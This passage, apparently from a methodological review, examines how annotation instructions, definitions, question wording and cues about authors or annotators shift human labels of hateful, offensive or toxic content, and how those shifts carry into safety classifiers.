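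The formula's assumptions, such as normally distributed severity, still need checking in each case. *Fairness On The Ground* gives a counterexample in which posts fall into three clumps, which are obviously violating, obviously benign and ambiguous. If the threshold lies in a gap between clumps, it can move a long way without changing any labels, and the formula will give a shift of zero. A tiny movement inside the ambiguous clump can change many labels, so the formula will give a large shift.

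The formula also assumes that perceived severity has the same spread in both conditions. Suppose a confusing instruction makes judgments more erratic, increasing the spread by 20% without changing the average severity or the threshold. A prevalence of 5% then becomes 8.5%, and the formula gives a false shift of 0.27. At a prevalence of 50%, the same increase in spread would have no effect. Testing a cue on both rare and common kinds of harm can help distinguish more erratic judgment from a lower threshold.

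Finally, the formula pools items and annotators. It measures shifts in standard deviations of the whole pool, so the same change in judgment produces a smaller shift in a dataset with more varied content. The pooled figure also doesn't show differences between annotators. If half of them lower their threshold by 0.6 and the rest keep theirs the same, a prevalence of 30% rises to about 41.5%, nearly the same as if everyone had lowered theirs by 0.3.

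### Why borderline items move most

A threshold shift changes a label only when an item's perceived severity falls between the old threshold and the new one. This happens often with borderline items and seldom with extreme ones. For example, a cue might raise the chance that an annotator calls a borderline comment harmful from 45% to 55%. The same threshold shift would raise the chance from 2% to just under 4% for a mild comment, and from 98% to 99% for a vicious one.

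Disagreement between annotators shows roughly where the borderline items are. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a dataset in which annotators labeled posts as hateful, offensive or normal. It found that 42.6% of all disagreement concerned the line between hateful and offensive, and that annotators disagreed about 67.9% of offensive posts but only 35.5% of normal ones. These figures don't measure the effect of any particular cue, but a cue that changes the threshold for "hateful" should mostly affect posts near the line between hateful and offensive.

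The measured effect therefore depends on the choice of items. Instructions will barely change the labels in an experiment that uses only slurs and birthday greetings. They will change many more if all the items are disputed posts, and the effect in percentage points will then overstate what the same instructions would do to labels on ordinary traffic.

### More raters, same shift

Projects usually try to improve unreliable labels by adding raters. This works for errors that differ from rater to rater, which shrink in the average with the square root of the number of raters. If individual harm scores vary around the item's severity with a standard deviation of 2 points, the average of 4 raters' scores has a random error of about 1 point, and the average of 100 raters' scores has a random error of about 0.2.

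Suppose the instructions make every rater score half a point too high. The average is then half a point too high whether there are 4 raters or 100. With 100, the people running the project may even be more confident in the wrong score.

Rating more items doesn't reveal the effect of the annotation instrument either. Reiter and colleagues compared 44,900 human ratings of the same 3,000 tweets, collected with five versions of the instrument. The variance in estimated prevalence was 13 to 15 times what the sampling of tweets alone would produce. Rating 30,000 tweets with one version would have reduced the sampling error but not revealed the differences between versions.

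Majority voting can make a shared shift larger. If each of five raters independently says "harmful" with probability p, the chance that at least three do so is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose a cue raises the probability that each rater calls an item harmful from 45% to 55%. If five independent raters decide the label by majority vote, the chance that the item is labeled harmful rises from 41% to 59%, so a 10-point change in individual answers becomes an 18-point change in the chance of that label. With 25 raters, the chance rises from about 31% to 69%. The shift grows because a larger vote more reliably reflects whether the individual probability is above or below 50%, and the cue has moved that probability from below to above.

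In clear cases, voting instead reduces the cue's effect. If the cue raises each rater's probability of choosing "harmful" from 5% to 9%, the chance of a "harmful" majority among five raters rises from 0.1% to 0.6%. A five-rater vote enlarges small changes when each rater's probability is between about 24% and 76%, and reduces them outside that range.

The net effect on a whole dataset depends on its mix of items. Suppose that differences between items account for 60% of the variance in perceived severity and random error accounts for the rest. If a cue raises the share of individual answers that are "harmful" from 30% to 41%, then with very many raters per item, the share of items with a majority "harmful" label rises from 25% to 39%. The formula gives a shift of 0.3 for the individual answers and 0.39 for the majority labels, so two studies can be compared fairly only if both use the same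 kind of label.

### What a classifier learns from shifted labels

A safety classifier learns to predict which label an item would receive. Random labeling errors that are equally likely in both directions usually make it somewhat less accurate, but with enough examples the boundary between "harmful" and "safe" can stay roughly where it was. Chew and colleagues caution that label noise in real projects rarely fits this pattern, and cite work in which even random errors biased the trained model.

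When annotators' judgments shift in the same direction, the classifier learns a different boundary between harmful and harmless. Suppose that new instructions raise the share of items labeled harmful from 30% to 41%, and every item that was already labeled harmful stays that way. A classifier that learned the new labels perfectly would score 100% on test items labeled under the new instructions and 89% on items labeled under the old ones. Most projects set aside part of the same dataset for testing, so they would see only the 100% score.

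A model's scores can also improve without any improvement in discrimination. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies an AI model that judges building damage from images, argues that ordinary classification scores can't show whether a model has learned something or has only become more likely to flag everything as unsafe. It therefore reports d′ and the threshold alongside the usual scores.

Developers who know about a uniform shift can partly correct it. Many classifiers output a score before giving a yes or no. If annotators used a lower threshold for harm, the ranking of items stays largely intact, so the developer can raise the classifier's cutoff. This doesn't work when a cue has changed the perceived severity of only some items. A classifier trained on the diet jokes from the earlier example may learn that words about food predict harm, and raising the cutoff to let the jokes through would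 then let slurs through too.

Keeping every annotator's answer doesn't always solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* compared models trained on majority labels, on the spread of labels and on each annotator's labels separately, and none of them accurately distinguished hateful posts from offensive ones. The model that treated annotators separately correctly classified only 24.5% of the offensive posts on which annotators had disagreed.

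A threshold that is too low is most damaging when harmful content is rare. *Defining and Detecting Toxicity on Social Media* (2021) warns that, because harmless posts greatly outnumber toxic ones, lowering the threshold can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are toxic, and a classifier has a d′ of 2 and a threshold two standard deviations above the average harmless post. It catches 50 toxic posts and wrongly flags about 225 harmless ones. If its annotators' labels had taught it a threshold 0.3 standard deviations lower, it would catch 12 more toxic posts and wrongly flag another 216 harmless ones.

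## Definitions, instructions and the wording of the question

Instructions can shift annotators' threshold for harm, but they can also change the question annotators are answering. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive annotation, which asks people for their own view, from prescriptive annotation, which asks them to apply a stated rule even where their own judgment differs.

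### Asking for an opinion or applying a rule

Whether annotators should give their own opinions or follow a set policy depends on what the labels are for. Someone studying how women journalists see the harassment they receive wants their opinions, including their disagreements. A social media company that trains a model to enforce its content policy wants labels that follow the policy. Röttger and colleagues consider neither approach better in general, but they want each project to choose one and state which it chose.

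The choice also determines what disagreement means. In prescriptive annotation, two different labels for one post show that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are unclear, and the project can fix either problem. In descriptive annotation, both people may have answered correctly, or one may have misread the post, and the labels alone don't show which. A low agreement coefficient is therefore a warning sign in a prescriptive project but not necessarily in a descriptive one.

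Many projects have mixed the two. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 datasets of hateful or abusive text and could not clearly assign two of them to either approach. One gave annotators 11 detailed criteria for hate speech, but a criterion about using a "problematic" hashtag left them to decide what was problematic. The other had a short definition that depended partly on the author's intent, which annotators had to guess.

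Röttger and colleagues tested how much the approach matters by randomly dividing 60 British annotators into three groups of 20. Everyone labeled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not, in the same order. The descriptive group read the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group read "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a link to detailed guidelines. A control group read the prescriptive question with a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or its members.

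| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), was far higher with the detailed guidelines, while the one-sentence definition produced no more agreement than asking for opinions. The control and descriptive groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed about. People who get a brief rule apparently fill the gaps with their own views, so asking whether a post "meets the criteria" is not enough to make annotation prescriptive.

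The experiment doesn't quite isolate the effect of the guidelines. The prescriptive group also read that the researchers wanted objective judgments and that participants should disregard their feelings, a request that wasn't in the control group's prompt. The guidelines are the more likely cause of such a large difference, but the request may have contributed.

Röttger and colleagues kept only tweets on which three labelers in an earlier project had split two to one. This choice also matters, because guidelines can resolve the most disagreement in such borderline cases.

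Röttger and colleagues don't report the share of tweets that each group labeled hateful, but their agreement figures nearly determine it. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives

chance agreement = (observed agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa)

For yes-or-no labels, chance agreement is also p² + (1 − p)², where p is prevalence, the proportion of labels that are "hateful". If the percentages are averages over pairs of annotators, prevalence was about 21% in the descriptive group, 20% in the control group and 17% in the prescriptive group. The formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p, so the figures could instead be 79%, 80% and 83%.

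If all three groups were on the same side of 50%, the detailed guidelines shifted the threshold by only about 0.12 compared with asking for opinions. The threshold may not have moved at all, because guidelines make judgments less erratic, and a spread about 13% narrower would change prevalence by the same amount. A project that tracked only prevalence could have missed nearly all of the guidelines' effect.

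Even detailed guidelines can't cover every post, including the roughly 300 pages that Facebook's moderators worked from, according to a 2021 leak. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets should be prescriptive because they are used to train classifiers, but notes that experts can disagree even when they apply criminal law. Annotators may also agree closely on a rule that other people would reject, though if the rule is written down, those people can at least read it and object.

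### Hateful, offensive and toxic

Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *How We Define Harm Impacts Data Annotations* that annotators use "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic" differently, though researchers often treat such words for harmful content as interchangeable.

The data consist of 3,481 comments on political news from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Five American crowdworkers marked each comment true or false for "hateful", "offensive" and "toxic". The instructions defined "hateful" as Kern and colleagues' tutorial did, based on hatred towards a group or an intent to humiliate or insult its members. They defined an offensive comment as one that "contains hurtful, derogatory, or obscene comments", and a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make readers want to leave the discussion.

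Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *"HOT" ChatGPT*, counted the majority votes. The last column converts the difference in prevalence between "hateful" and each other word into a threshold shift.

| Label | Comments | Prevalence | Shift from "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 404 | 11.6% | – |
| Toxic | 803 | 23.1% | 0.46 |
| Offensive | 862 | 24.8% | 0.51 |

The comments were selected using classifiers to include more harmful ones than a random sample would, so these percentages don't describe ordinary comment sections. The comparison between words still holds for this sample. With the same comments and annotators, a dataset of "offensive" comments would have had more than twice as many positive labels as a dataset of "hateful" ones.

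Replacing "offensive" with "toxic" would change the labels of 421 comments, or 12% of the total, even though the table shows a threshold shift of only 0.05 between the two words. Of these comments, 240 were labeled offensive but not toxic, and 181 toxic but not offensive. These changes largely offset each other, so prevalence would move by less than two percentage points.

Of the 404 comments judged hateful, 97 were not judged offensive. If annotators had placed every comment on one scale of severity and used a higher threshold for hate, all 404 would also have been judged offensive. Some of the 97 may be accidents of a five-person vote, in which one changed answer can reverse the result, but the pattern suggests that "hateful" and "offensive" refer to partly different qualities. The shift of 0.51 is therefore useful for comparing sizes but doesn't describe how people judged.

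*Subjective Isms?* (2024) gives a reason to expect this. It argues that hate and offence are separate concepts that differ in scope and purpose. The European Institute for Gender Equality, for example, identifies sexism by the presence of a gendered stereotype, whether or not anyone takes offence. A reader could therefore correctly call a joke about women drivers sexist even if they found it too stale to be offensive.

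The definitions explain only part of how annotators used the words. In a follow-up, *Using Off-the-Shelf Harmful Content Detection Models*, Schöpke-Gonzalez, Wu and colleagues (2025) hand-coded about 900 of the comments for features such as sarcasm, threats and the comment's target. They then tested which features predicted which label in the 823 comments directed at someone or something.

Insults and name-calling made all three labels more likely. Sarcasm raised the odds of "toxic" by 19% and had no clear relation to the other two labels. Threats raised the odds of "toxic" by 41% and of "hateful" by 15%. Yet the labels' definitions mention neither sarcasm nor threats.

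The definition of "hateful" mentions a targeted group, and comments directed at a group or an individual had 34% higher odds of that label. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues count this as support for their prediction, but the result was significant only at the 10% level. The same feature raised the odds of "toxic" by 53%, with stronger statistical support, even though the definition of "toxic" does not mention a target. The coding also put groups and individuals in one category. The 34% result is therefore weak evidence that annotators reserved "hateful" for attacks on groups.

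Annotators could observe some parts of the definitions, such as obscene words, but had to imagine others, such as whether the author meant to humiliate anyone or whether readers left the discussion. Schöpke-Gonzalez and colleagues cite research showing that tweets rated as toxic by Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, tend to draw more replies. Some readers may leave a thread while others argue, but the labels probably don't track departures very closely.

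Raters' general tendency to use a label also strongly predicted whether they applied it to a comment, for all three labels. The estimated effect of this tendency looks much larger than that of sarcasm or threats, partly because it compares raters who never use the label with raters who always do. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.5 for every label. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the ranking of the three labels by agreement was uncertain.

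The study did not assign definitions at random. The same people applied all three words to each comment, which may have led them to look for differences they would have ignored if they had seen only one word. Each word also came with its own definition, so the effect of the word can't be separated from the effect of the definition. A researcher could separate them by giving some annotators the word "toxic" with the definition of "offensive", and others the word "offensive" with that same definition.

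People and an AI model may use words differently even when given the same definitions. Li, Fan and colleagues gave these definitions to GPT-3.5, which largely treated hateful and offensive comments as subsets of toxic ones. The human majority, however, judged 101 of the 404 hateful comments and 240 of the 862 offensive ones not toxic.

### Harmful to whom

The meaning of a question about whether something is "harmful" can change with the person it names as potentially harmed. Sap and colleagues (2019) contrasted "offensive to you" with offensive "to anyone". Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, measured a similar contrast with AI-generated images. They used 1,000 pairs, each an image and the prompt that produced it, from a collection of attempts to make image models produce harmful pictures. Each of the 637 annotators rated about 50 pairs.

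For each pair, annotators answered "How harmful do you find this?" and "How harmful would others find this?" on a five-point scale, which the researchers scored from 0 to 4. In every group, the average was higher for the question about others. Small mismatches in the last column are presumably due to rounding.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
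| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |

These are differences in average scores, not in the share of images that people called harmful, so they can't be converted into threshold shifts. Because most averages for harm to self were below 1 on the four-step scale, a gap of about 0.3 can be a large relative increase. Asking about harm to others raised the average by 48% among Latinx annotators and by 13% among Black annotators.

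The wording also affects how much ratings differ between demographic groups. Average ratings for harm to self range from 0.70 among White annotators to 1.09 among Black annotators, a difference of 0.39. For harm to others, the ethnic groups with the lowest and highest averages differ by only 0.20. The difference between men and women is 0.21 for harm to self and 0.08 for harm to others. A project that asks about harm to others would therefore find smaller differences between these groups' average ratings than one that asks for personal reactions.

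The gaps may differ because people react more strongly to images of their own group. To check this, Wang and colleagues removed 350 sexual or gender-related pairs and compared men with women again. The difference between the men's and women's gaps barely changed. Removing 200 pairs related to race or nationality also barely affected the comparison between White and other annotators.

Annotators may instead have had different people in mind, since the question didn't specify who the "others" were. One might have imagined a typical adult and another a child or a trauma survivor. For example, one annotator, judging an image generated from a prompt for red paint over a sleeping man, predicted that people would mistake the paint for blood without the explanation. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the groups imagined different people or disagreed about how sensitive the same people were.

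It is also unclear which question produces more consistent answers. Wang and colleagues describe the ratings of harm to self as more consistent, but their reported agreement scores are 0.568 for self and 0.658 for others, which suggests the reverse.

Because the same people answered both questions, the study can't show how people would answer if a project asked only one of them. People might assume that two similar questions call for different answers, which could widen the gap between their answers, or they might base their second answer on the first, which could narrow it. A randomized test would give each question to a separate group.

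The annotators' written comments show that a question and its instructions don't fully determine what people judge. The instructions told annotators to prioritize the image, but some also assessed the prompt and wrote, for instance, that the prompt was racist and the picture was not. Others treated a distorted face as a sign of pain, although the instructions didn't mention image quality.

### Changing one instruction at a time

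Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, came closer to testing wording directly. They wrote ten versions of an instruction for rating offensiveness, and each annotator saw only one. The basic version asked how people would rate a text's offensiveness using five labels, from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive". The other nine versions each made one kind of change to it.

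Ten people rated each text under each version of the instruction. There were roughly 150 texts, about a tenth of an existing dataset, with equal numbers from each level of offensiveness in the original labels. Each annotator rated 20 texts, with the instruction repeated before each one, and answered two attention checks.

Li, Papay and Klinger compared the ratings from each changed version with those from the basic version. They used a chi-squared statistic, which adds up the differences between the two sets of ratings over all the texts.

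| Change to the instruction | Chi-squared | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-point scale instead of five labels | 704.2 | p < 0.001 |
| Definitions of offensiveness and of each label | 631.8 | p < 0.01 |
| Labels "not offensive", "mild", "moderate", "strong", "extreme" | 621.4 | p < 0.01 |
| Request for a confidence score | 612.2 | p < 0.05 |
| Labels in reverse order | 607.2 | p < 0.05 |
| "And" instead of "or" before the last label | 562.9 | not significant |
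| "Please be careful with your rating" | 530.9 | not significant |
| Labels in capitals | 529.4 | not significant |
| "Offensive" misspelled in the labels | 511.3 | not significant |

Most changes to the answer options or their meaning had detectable effects on the ratings, while cosmetic changes did not, which is roughly what one would hope for from attentive annotators. The exception was reversing the labels, which affected the ratings even though the options stayed the same.

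The tests don't show whether annotators who saw the definitions became stricter, more lenient, or stricter about some texts and more lenient about others. Chi-squared grows with the number of ratings, so it doesn't measure practical importance. There is also no prevalence figure from which to calculate a threshold shift.

Ten ratings per text are too few to measure reliably how people judge it. If each annotator has a 50% chance of calling a text at least moderately offensive, two groups of ten who follow the *same* instruction will differ by two or more votes about half the time. With 20 ratings spread over two instructions and five labels, the average cell contains only two ratings, which is too few for the usual chi-squared approximation to be reliable.

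Pooling the texts helps, but Li, Papay and Klinger had to assume that the results for different texts were independent. They were not fully independent, because each person rated 20 texts. If a few unusually strict people happen to get the version with a confidence score, their strictness affects every text they rate, and the test counts it as repeated evidence that the wording matters. The roughly 1,500 ratings per version came from only about 75 people, so the published significance levels probably overstate the evidence.

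Making nine comparisons also increases the likelihood that at least one will appear significant by chance. A common correction would lower the significance cutoff from 0.05 to about 0.006. The result for the seven-point scale would still be significant, but the results for the reversed labels and the confidence request would not. However, the seven-point answers must be converted to five labels, and the conversion rule can itself create differences.

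The nonsignificant results don't prove that those changes have no effect. In a parallel experiment where people named the emotion in a text, both a misspelling in the labels and the request to be careful had significant effects. Misspelling one of thirteen emotions may confuse people more than dropping the last letter of "offensive". The difference between the two experiments could also be partly due to chance.

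Li, Papay and Klinger gave the same instructions to five openly available language models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, and collected 100 answers per text. They measured how far each change moved the answers from those under the basic version, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions. Across the two tasks, the average was 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average for people doesn't show that wording affected them more, because ten human answers vary more by chance than a hundred model answers.

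The standard deviation of these distances across versions was 0.14 for the models and 0.03 for people, so the models' answers depended more on which change the researchers made. New answer labels had large effects on both. Typing errors and reversed labels affected the models more, although the largest model was the most stable. The researchers included six of the nine changes in the human experiment because of how much or how little they had moved the models' answers, so the list isn't a representative sample of possible wordings.

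People and models tended to give more similar answers when both received the same instructions, particularly with the seven-point scale and the full definitions. Someone who compares an AI judge with human annotators under different instructions may therefore blame the judge for a difference that the wording caused.

### Definition effect or fault

The reversed labels are the easiest case to classify. The question and options mean the same thing in either order, so if the order does affect the ratings, that effect is a fault. The confidence request doesn't change the meaning of "offensive" either, but it may make people think harder. In that case, the fault could lie with the version that didn't ask for confidence.

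The effects of new answer labels are harder to classify. "Extreme" is stronger than "very offensive", so an annotator who chooses it less often has understood the instruction. The difference becomes a fault if the project treats the two labels as equivalent. Similarly, people should spread their answers differently over seven points than over five. This becomes a problem if a project sets a cutoff on each scale, claims that the two cutoffs mean the same thing, and gets different shares of harmful texts.

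Adding a definition may change the question. In their basic instruction, Li, Papay and Klinger asked how "you" would rate a text. Their added definition described how likely the text was to be perceived as inappropriate, insulting or harmful "in a general social context", which moves the question from the annotator's own reaction towards other people's, much like the contrast Wang and colleagues measured. At least part of any resulting change in ratings is an effect of the definition.

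Researchers can test for a definition effect by looking at which labels change. Suppose one group says whether posts feel hateful, and another labels a post hateful only if it is abusive and targets a protected group. An insult to a referee may lose its "hateful" label under the second definition, while a slur against a religious minority should keep it. If the labels for such slurs change as often as the labels for insults to referees, the difference in definitions is a poor explanation for the changes.

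This test needs two definitions, and many projects provide only one or none. Davidson and colleagues, whose 2017 definition of hate speech many later projects reused, asked annotators to separate hate speech from offensive language without defining "offensive", so each annotator had to supply a meaning. If a later project adds a definition and some labels change, the annotators who had a different meaning in mind are now answering a different question. The original instruction was at fault because it let annotators answer different questions under the same label.

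## Cues about who is speaking and who is judging

Giving annotators a new definition changes the question they answer. Telling them who wrote a post changes only what they know about the post, and asking about their own lives beforehand may change what they notice in it. Researchers have described the last two as priming, though neither is much like the priming task in which people unscramble hostile sentences.

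Annotators' own identities can also affect their labels. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance et al., 2025) found that members of the group a post was about disagreed with outsiders on 27.5% of posts, but *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found no clear difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they rated tweets in African American English. A cue can change labels even when the annotators come from the same pool.

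### The author's dialect and race

Some everyday words in African American English, a dialect many Black Americans speak, count as swearing or slurs elsewhere. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) shows that such words can raise a classifier's toxicity scores. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

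Sap and colleagues then trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labeled tweets and used a word-based model to estimate each tweet's dialect. Among tweets that annotators had not labeled offensive, the classifier trained on Davidson and colleagues' labels flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in the English that the dialect model associated with white Americans. Among tweets not labeled abusive, the classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' labels flagged 26.0% of the first group and 4.5% of the second as abusive. These errors are measured against the annotators' labels, so they are in addition to any bias in the labels.

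Sap and colleagues tested whether a cue could change the labels by collecting new ratings of 1,351 tweets from crowdworkers, about three quarters of whom were white. Each tweet got five ratings in each of three conditions, and no worker took part in more than one condition. The control group saw only the tweet. The dialect group also read which dialect "our AI system" had assigned to the tweet, and the race group read, for example, that the author was "likely Black/African American". All the workers said whether the tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

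The table shows the answers for tweets in African American English. The last column expresses the change in "yes" answers as a rise in the threshold. A rise means that annotators became more lenient.

| Question and condition | Yes | Maybe | No | Rise in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To anyone: control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | – |
| To anyone: dialect | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 0.25 |
| To anyone: race | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 0.33 |
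| To you: control | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% | – |
| To you: dialect | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% | 0.12 |
| To you: race | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% | 0.30 |

The race cue raised the threshold by about a third of a standard deviation on both questions. All the differences from the control group were statistically significant except the effect of the dialect cue on "offensive to you".

The race cue looks stronger than the dialect cue partly because of how the table treats "maybe". The race group gave fewer "yes" and "no" answers than the dialect group, and more "maybe" answers. If a project counted "maybe" as offensive, the dialect cue would raise the threshold for "offensive to anyone" by 0.31 and the race cue would raise it by 0.24.

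As in Li, Papay and Klinger's experiment, the significance tests probably overstate the evidence, because the race group had only 81 workers, who must have given roughly 80 ratings each. Sap and colleagues also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so although the 12-point drop in "yes" answers is encouraging, the experiment doesn't show how much of the 37-point gap in false alarms would disappear.

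### Is it priming?

Sap and colleagues called their method "dialect and race priming", but workers in those conditions also received guidance on how to label. They read that certain words are "usually less toxic when used by a minority", and that it was therefore useful to know the author's dialect or identity. The race group also saw examples with the author's race and the expected label, including a tweet by a Black author that contained a reclaimed slur and was labelled "not toxic". Workers who then gave a similar tweet the same label may just have been following the instructions.

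The workers also had a reason to follow these hints, because the instruction page warned that anyone whose responses were "very different from what we're looking for" might get a quota on further tasks. Even if the control group read the same warning, only the other two groups had a strong hint about what the researchers were looking for.

The dialect model worked from the words of the tweet, so a worker who knew African American English could have recognized the dialect without the cue. For that worker, the cue was a reminder, close to an ordinary prime. It gave new information to workers who didn't know the dialect. If one of them then decided that a word was a friendly greeting and not a slur, the new label was probably better than the old one.

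Sap and colleagues raise another possibility, that workers didn't want to seem prejudiced. A white worker who has just read that the author is probably Black may hesitate to click "offensive", whatever the tweet contains.

Researchers could help separate these explanations by comparing posts that contain words whose meaning depends on the speaker, such as reclaimed slurs, with posts that contain plain insults, such as "You are a moron". They would randomly describe each post's author as Black, as white or not at all, and leave out the sentence about words being less toxic. Annotators who use the information sensibly should judge reclaimed words more leniently when the author is Black and perhaps more strictly when the author is white, but their judgments of the insults should not change. Annotators who fear seeming prejudiced should also judge insults from Black authors more leniently. If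 annotators have both motives, leniency towards Black authors should increase for both kinds of post, but more for the reclaimed words.

Another group of annotators could read about the dialect without learning anything about who wrote particular tweets. If their labels changed as much as the other groups' labels, a reminder about the dialect would be enough to explain the effect. Sap and colleagues' published percentages aren't enough to test this, because they cover only tweets in African American English and every cue matched the estimated dialect.

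It also isn't clear what a sensible update would be. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators whether they would report posts containing slurs against their own communities as hate speech. The annotators judged each post twice, once as if its author belonged to the community and once as if the author did not. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.18 for authors inside the community and 0.15 for authors outside it, so knowing the author's identity hardly helped the annotators agree. They came from professional networks such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and a sample this small can't represent whole communities. Still, such low agreement is hard to reconcile with an instruction that certain words "are considered harmless" when Black people use them.

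### Asking annotators about their own lives

Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, tried to bring annotators' own experience to mind before they judged any posts. They recruited 104 people in the United States and Canada, half of whom had direct experience of the topic they would rate, for example as migrants. The 30 posts were about immigration, religion or gender, and all were deliberately ambiguous, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

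Sixty participants first read a short scene, such as a boycott of a bakery that had celebrated a minority religious holiday. A chatbot asked them a few questions about how the scene related to their own lives, and a language model turned their answers into a first-person story that they could reopen while rating posts. The other 44 participants skipped these steps. Everyone rated ten posts on a five-point scale from "not harmful" to "clearly harmful" and explained each rating.

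The average rating was 2.78 without the conversation and 3.12 with it, a significant difference when each participant counted once (p = 0.029). The share of "clearly harmful" ratings rose from 9.5% to 17.3%, equivalent to lowering the threshold for that label by 0.37. The share of "not harmful" ratings fell from 23.2% to 17.3%, equivalent to lowering the threshold for any more severe label by 0.21. These shifts are about as large as those in Sap and colleagues' experiment, but toward stricter ratings. Ordinary posts may produce smaller shifts, since the researchers chose posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently.

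Recruiting people with direct experience had no detectable effect on harm ratings (p = 0.61), so the conversation had an effect that recruitment alone did not.

Participants who have just discussed hostility towards minorities with a chatbot could easily conclude that the researchers want them to take harm seriously. Munir and colleagues accept that this demand characteristic could explain the higher ratings. Their main evidence against it is that agreement fell after the conversation. They argue that agreement should have risen if the conversation had pushed people towards a shared answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.111 without the conversation and 0.066 with it. Entropy, which measures how widely the ratings of each post were spread, rose from 1.88 to 2.05 bits. It is 0 bits if everyone gives the same rating and about 2.3 bits if all five ratings are equally common.

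A demand characteristic that influences only some annotators can raise harm ratings and lower agreement at the same time. Suppose ten annotators would all have rated a post 3, but a hint about the expected answer leads five of them to rate it 4. The average rises by half a point, and the entropy of the ratings rises from 0 to 1 bit.

Participants may also have taken the conversation as a hint to give a *personal* answer. It was about their own lives, so a cooperative person would have tried to use their background in the ratings, and backgrounds differ. Munir and colleagues closely analyzed the explanations of twelve participants who had the conversation. Two of them ended all ten explanations with the same stock sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

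The breakdown by topic weakens the argument further. For posts about religion, the average rating rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same. For posts about gender, the average barely changed (2.94 to 2.88), but entropy rose from 1.74 to 2.11. Harm ratings therefore rose most where disagreement hardly grew, so the extra disagreement about gender can't rule out a demand characteristic in the ratings of religion. For immigration, which had more than half of the participants, agreement (alpha) rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096. Each topic had few posts, so these patterns are only suggestive.

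Falling agreement is evidence against the idea that everyone learned one "correct" answer and gave it, though it does little to rule out subtler demand effects. Munir and colleagues also argue that the harm results don't depend on self-report, but participants choose their harm ratings, and those who want to oblige the researchers can choose higher ones.

In a stronger test, the comparison group would have a chatbot conversation of the same length on an unrelated topic. Another group could read the scene without the conversation, since reading about a hostile boycott may itself have affected the ratings of posts about religion. Researchers could also tell some participants that reflection usually makes people find such posts *less* harmful. If ratings followed that stated expectation, the cause would probably be demand effects, meaning that participants gave the ratings they thought the researchers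 expected.

### Showing the conversation

Many datasets leave out the surrounding conversation, which contains much of what annotators might want to know about a speaker. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, give the example of a tweet that reads "I'm fucking hanging up now". It looks aggressive on its own, but the author is joking along with a friend who has just described an angry phone call.

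Experiments that showed annotators the surrounding conversation have produced opposite results. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups, one of which also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. They then collected labels for 20,000 more comments, half with context and half without. Menini and colleagues had crowdworkers label 8,018 tweets with all the earlier tweets in the thread, and about three months later had workers from the same pool label them without the thread. In the table, a positive shift means annotators were stricter with context.

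| Comments | Harmful without context | Harmful with context | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, same 250 comments | 4.4% | 6.4% | 0.18 |
| Wikipedia, different sets of 10,000 | 0.6% | 1.5% | 0.35 |
| Twitter, same 8,018 tweets | 18.4% | 10.0% | −0.38 |

The small Wikipedia experiment is weak evidence that context makes comments seem more toxic. Showing context changed the labels of nine comments to toxic and four to non-toxic. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The group with context was also asked whether the previous comment was less, more or equally toxic, a question the researchers added because workers had tended to ignore the context. That question may have made people think about toxicity as well as read the conversation.

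The kind of content probably explains part of the contradiction. Menini and colleagues' workers relied heavily on swear words when they couldn't see the thread. The correlation between swearing and the "abusive" label was 0.77 without the thread and 0.39 with it. On Twitter, context could show that many tweets that looked abusive were friendly or joking. Few of the Wikipedia comments looked toxic on their own, so there were few such misreadings for context to correct, though it could reveal that some innocent-looking replies were toxic.

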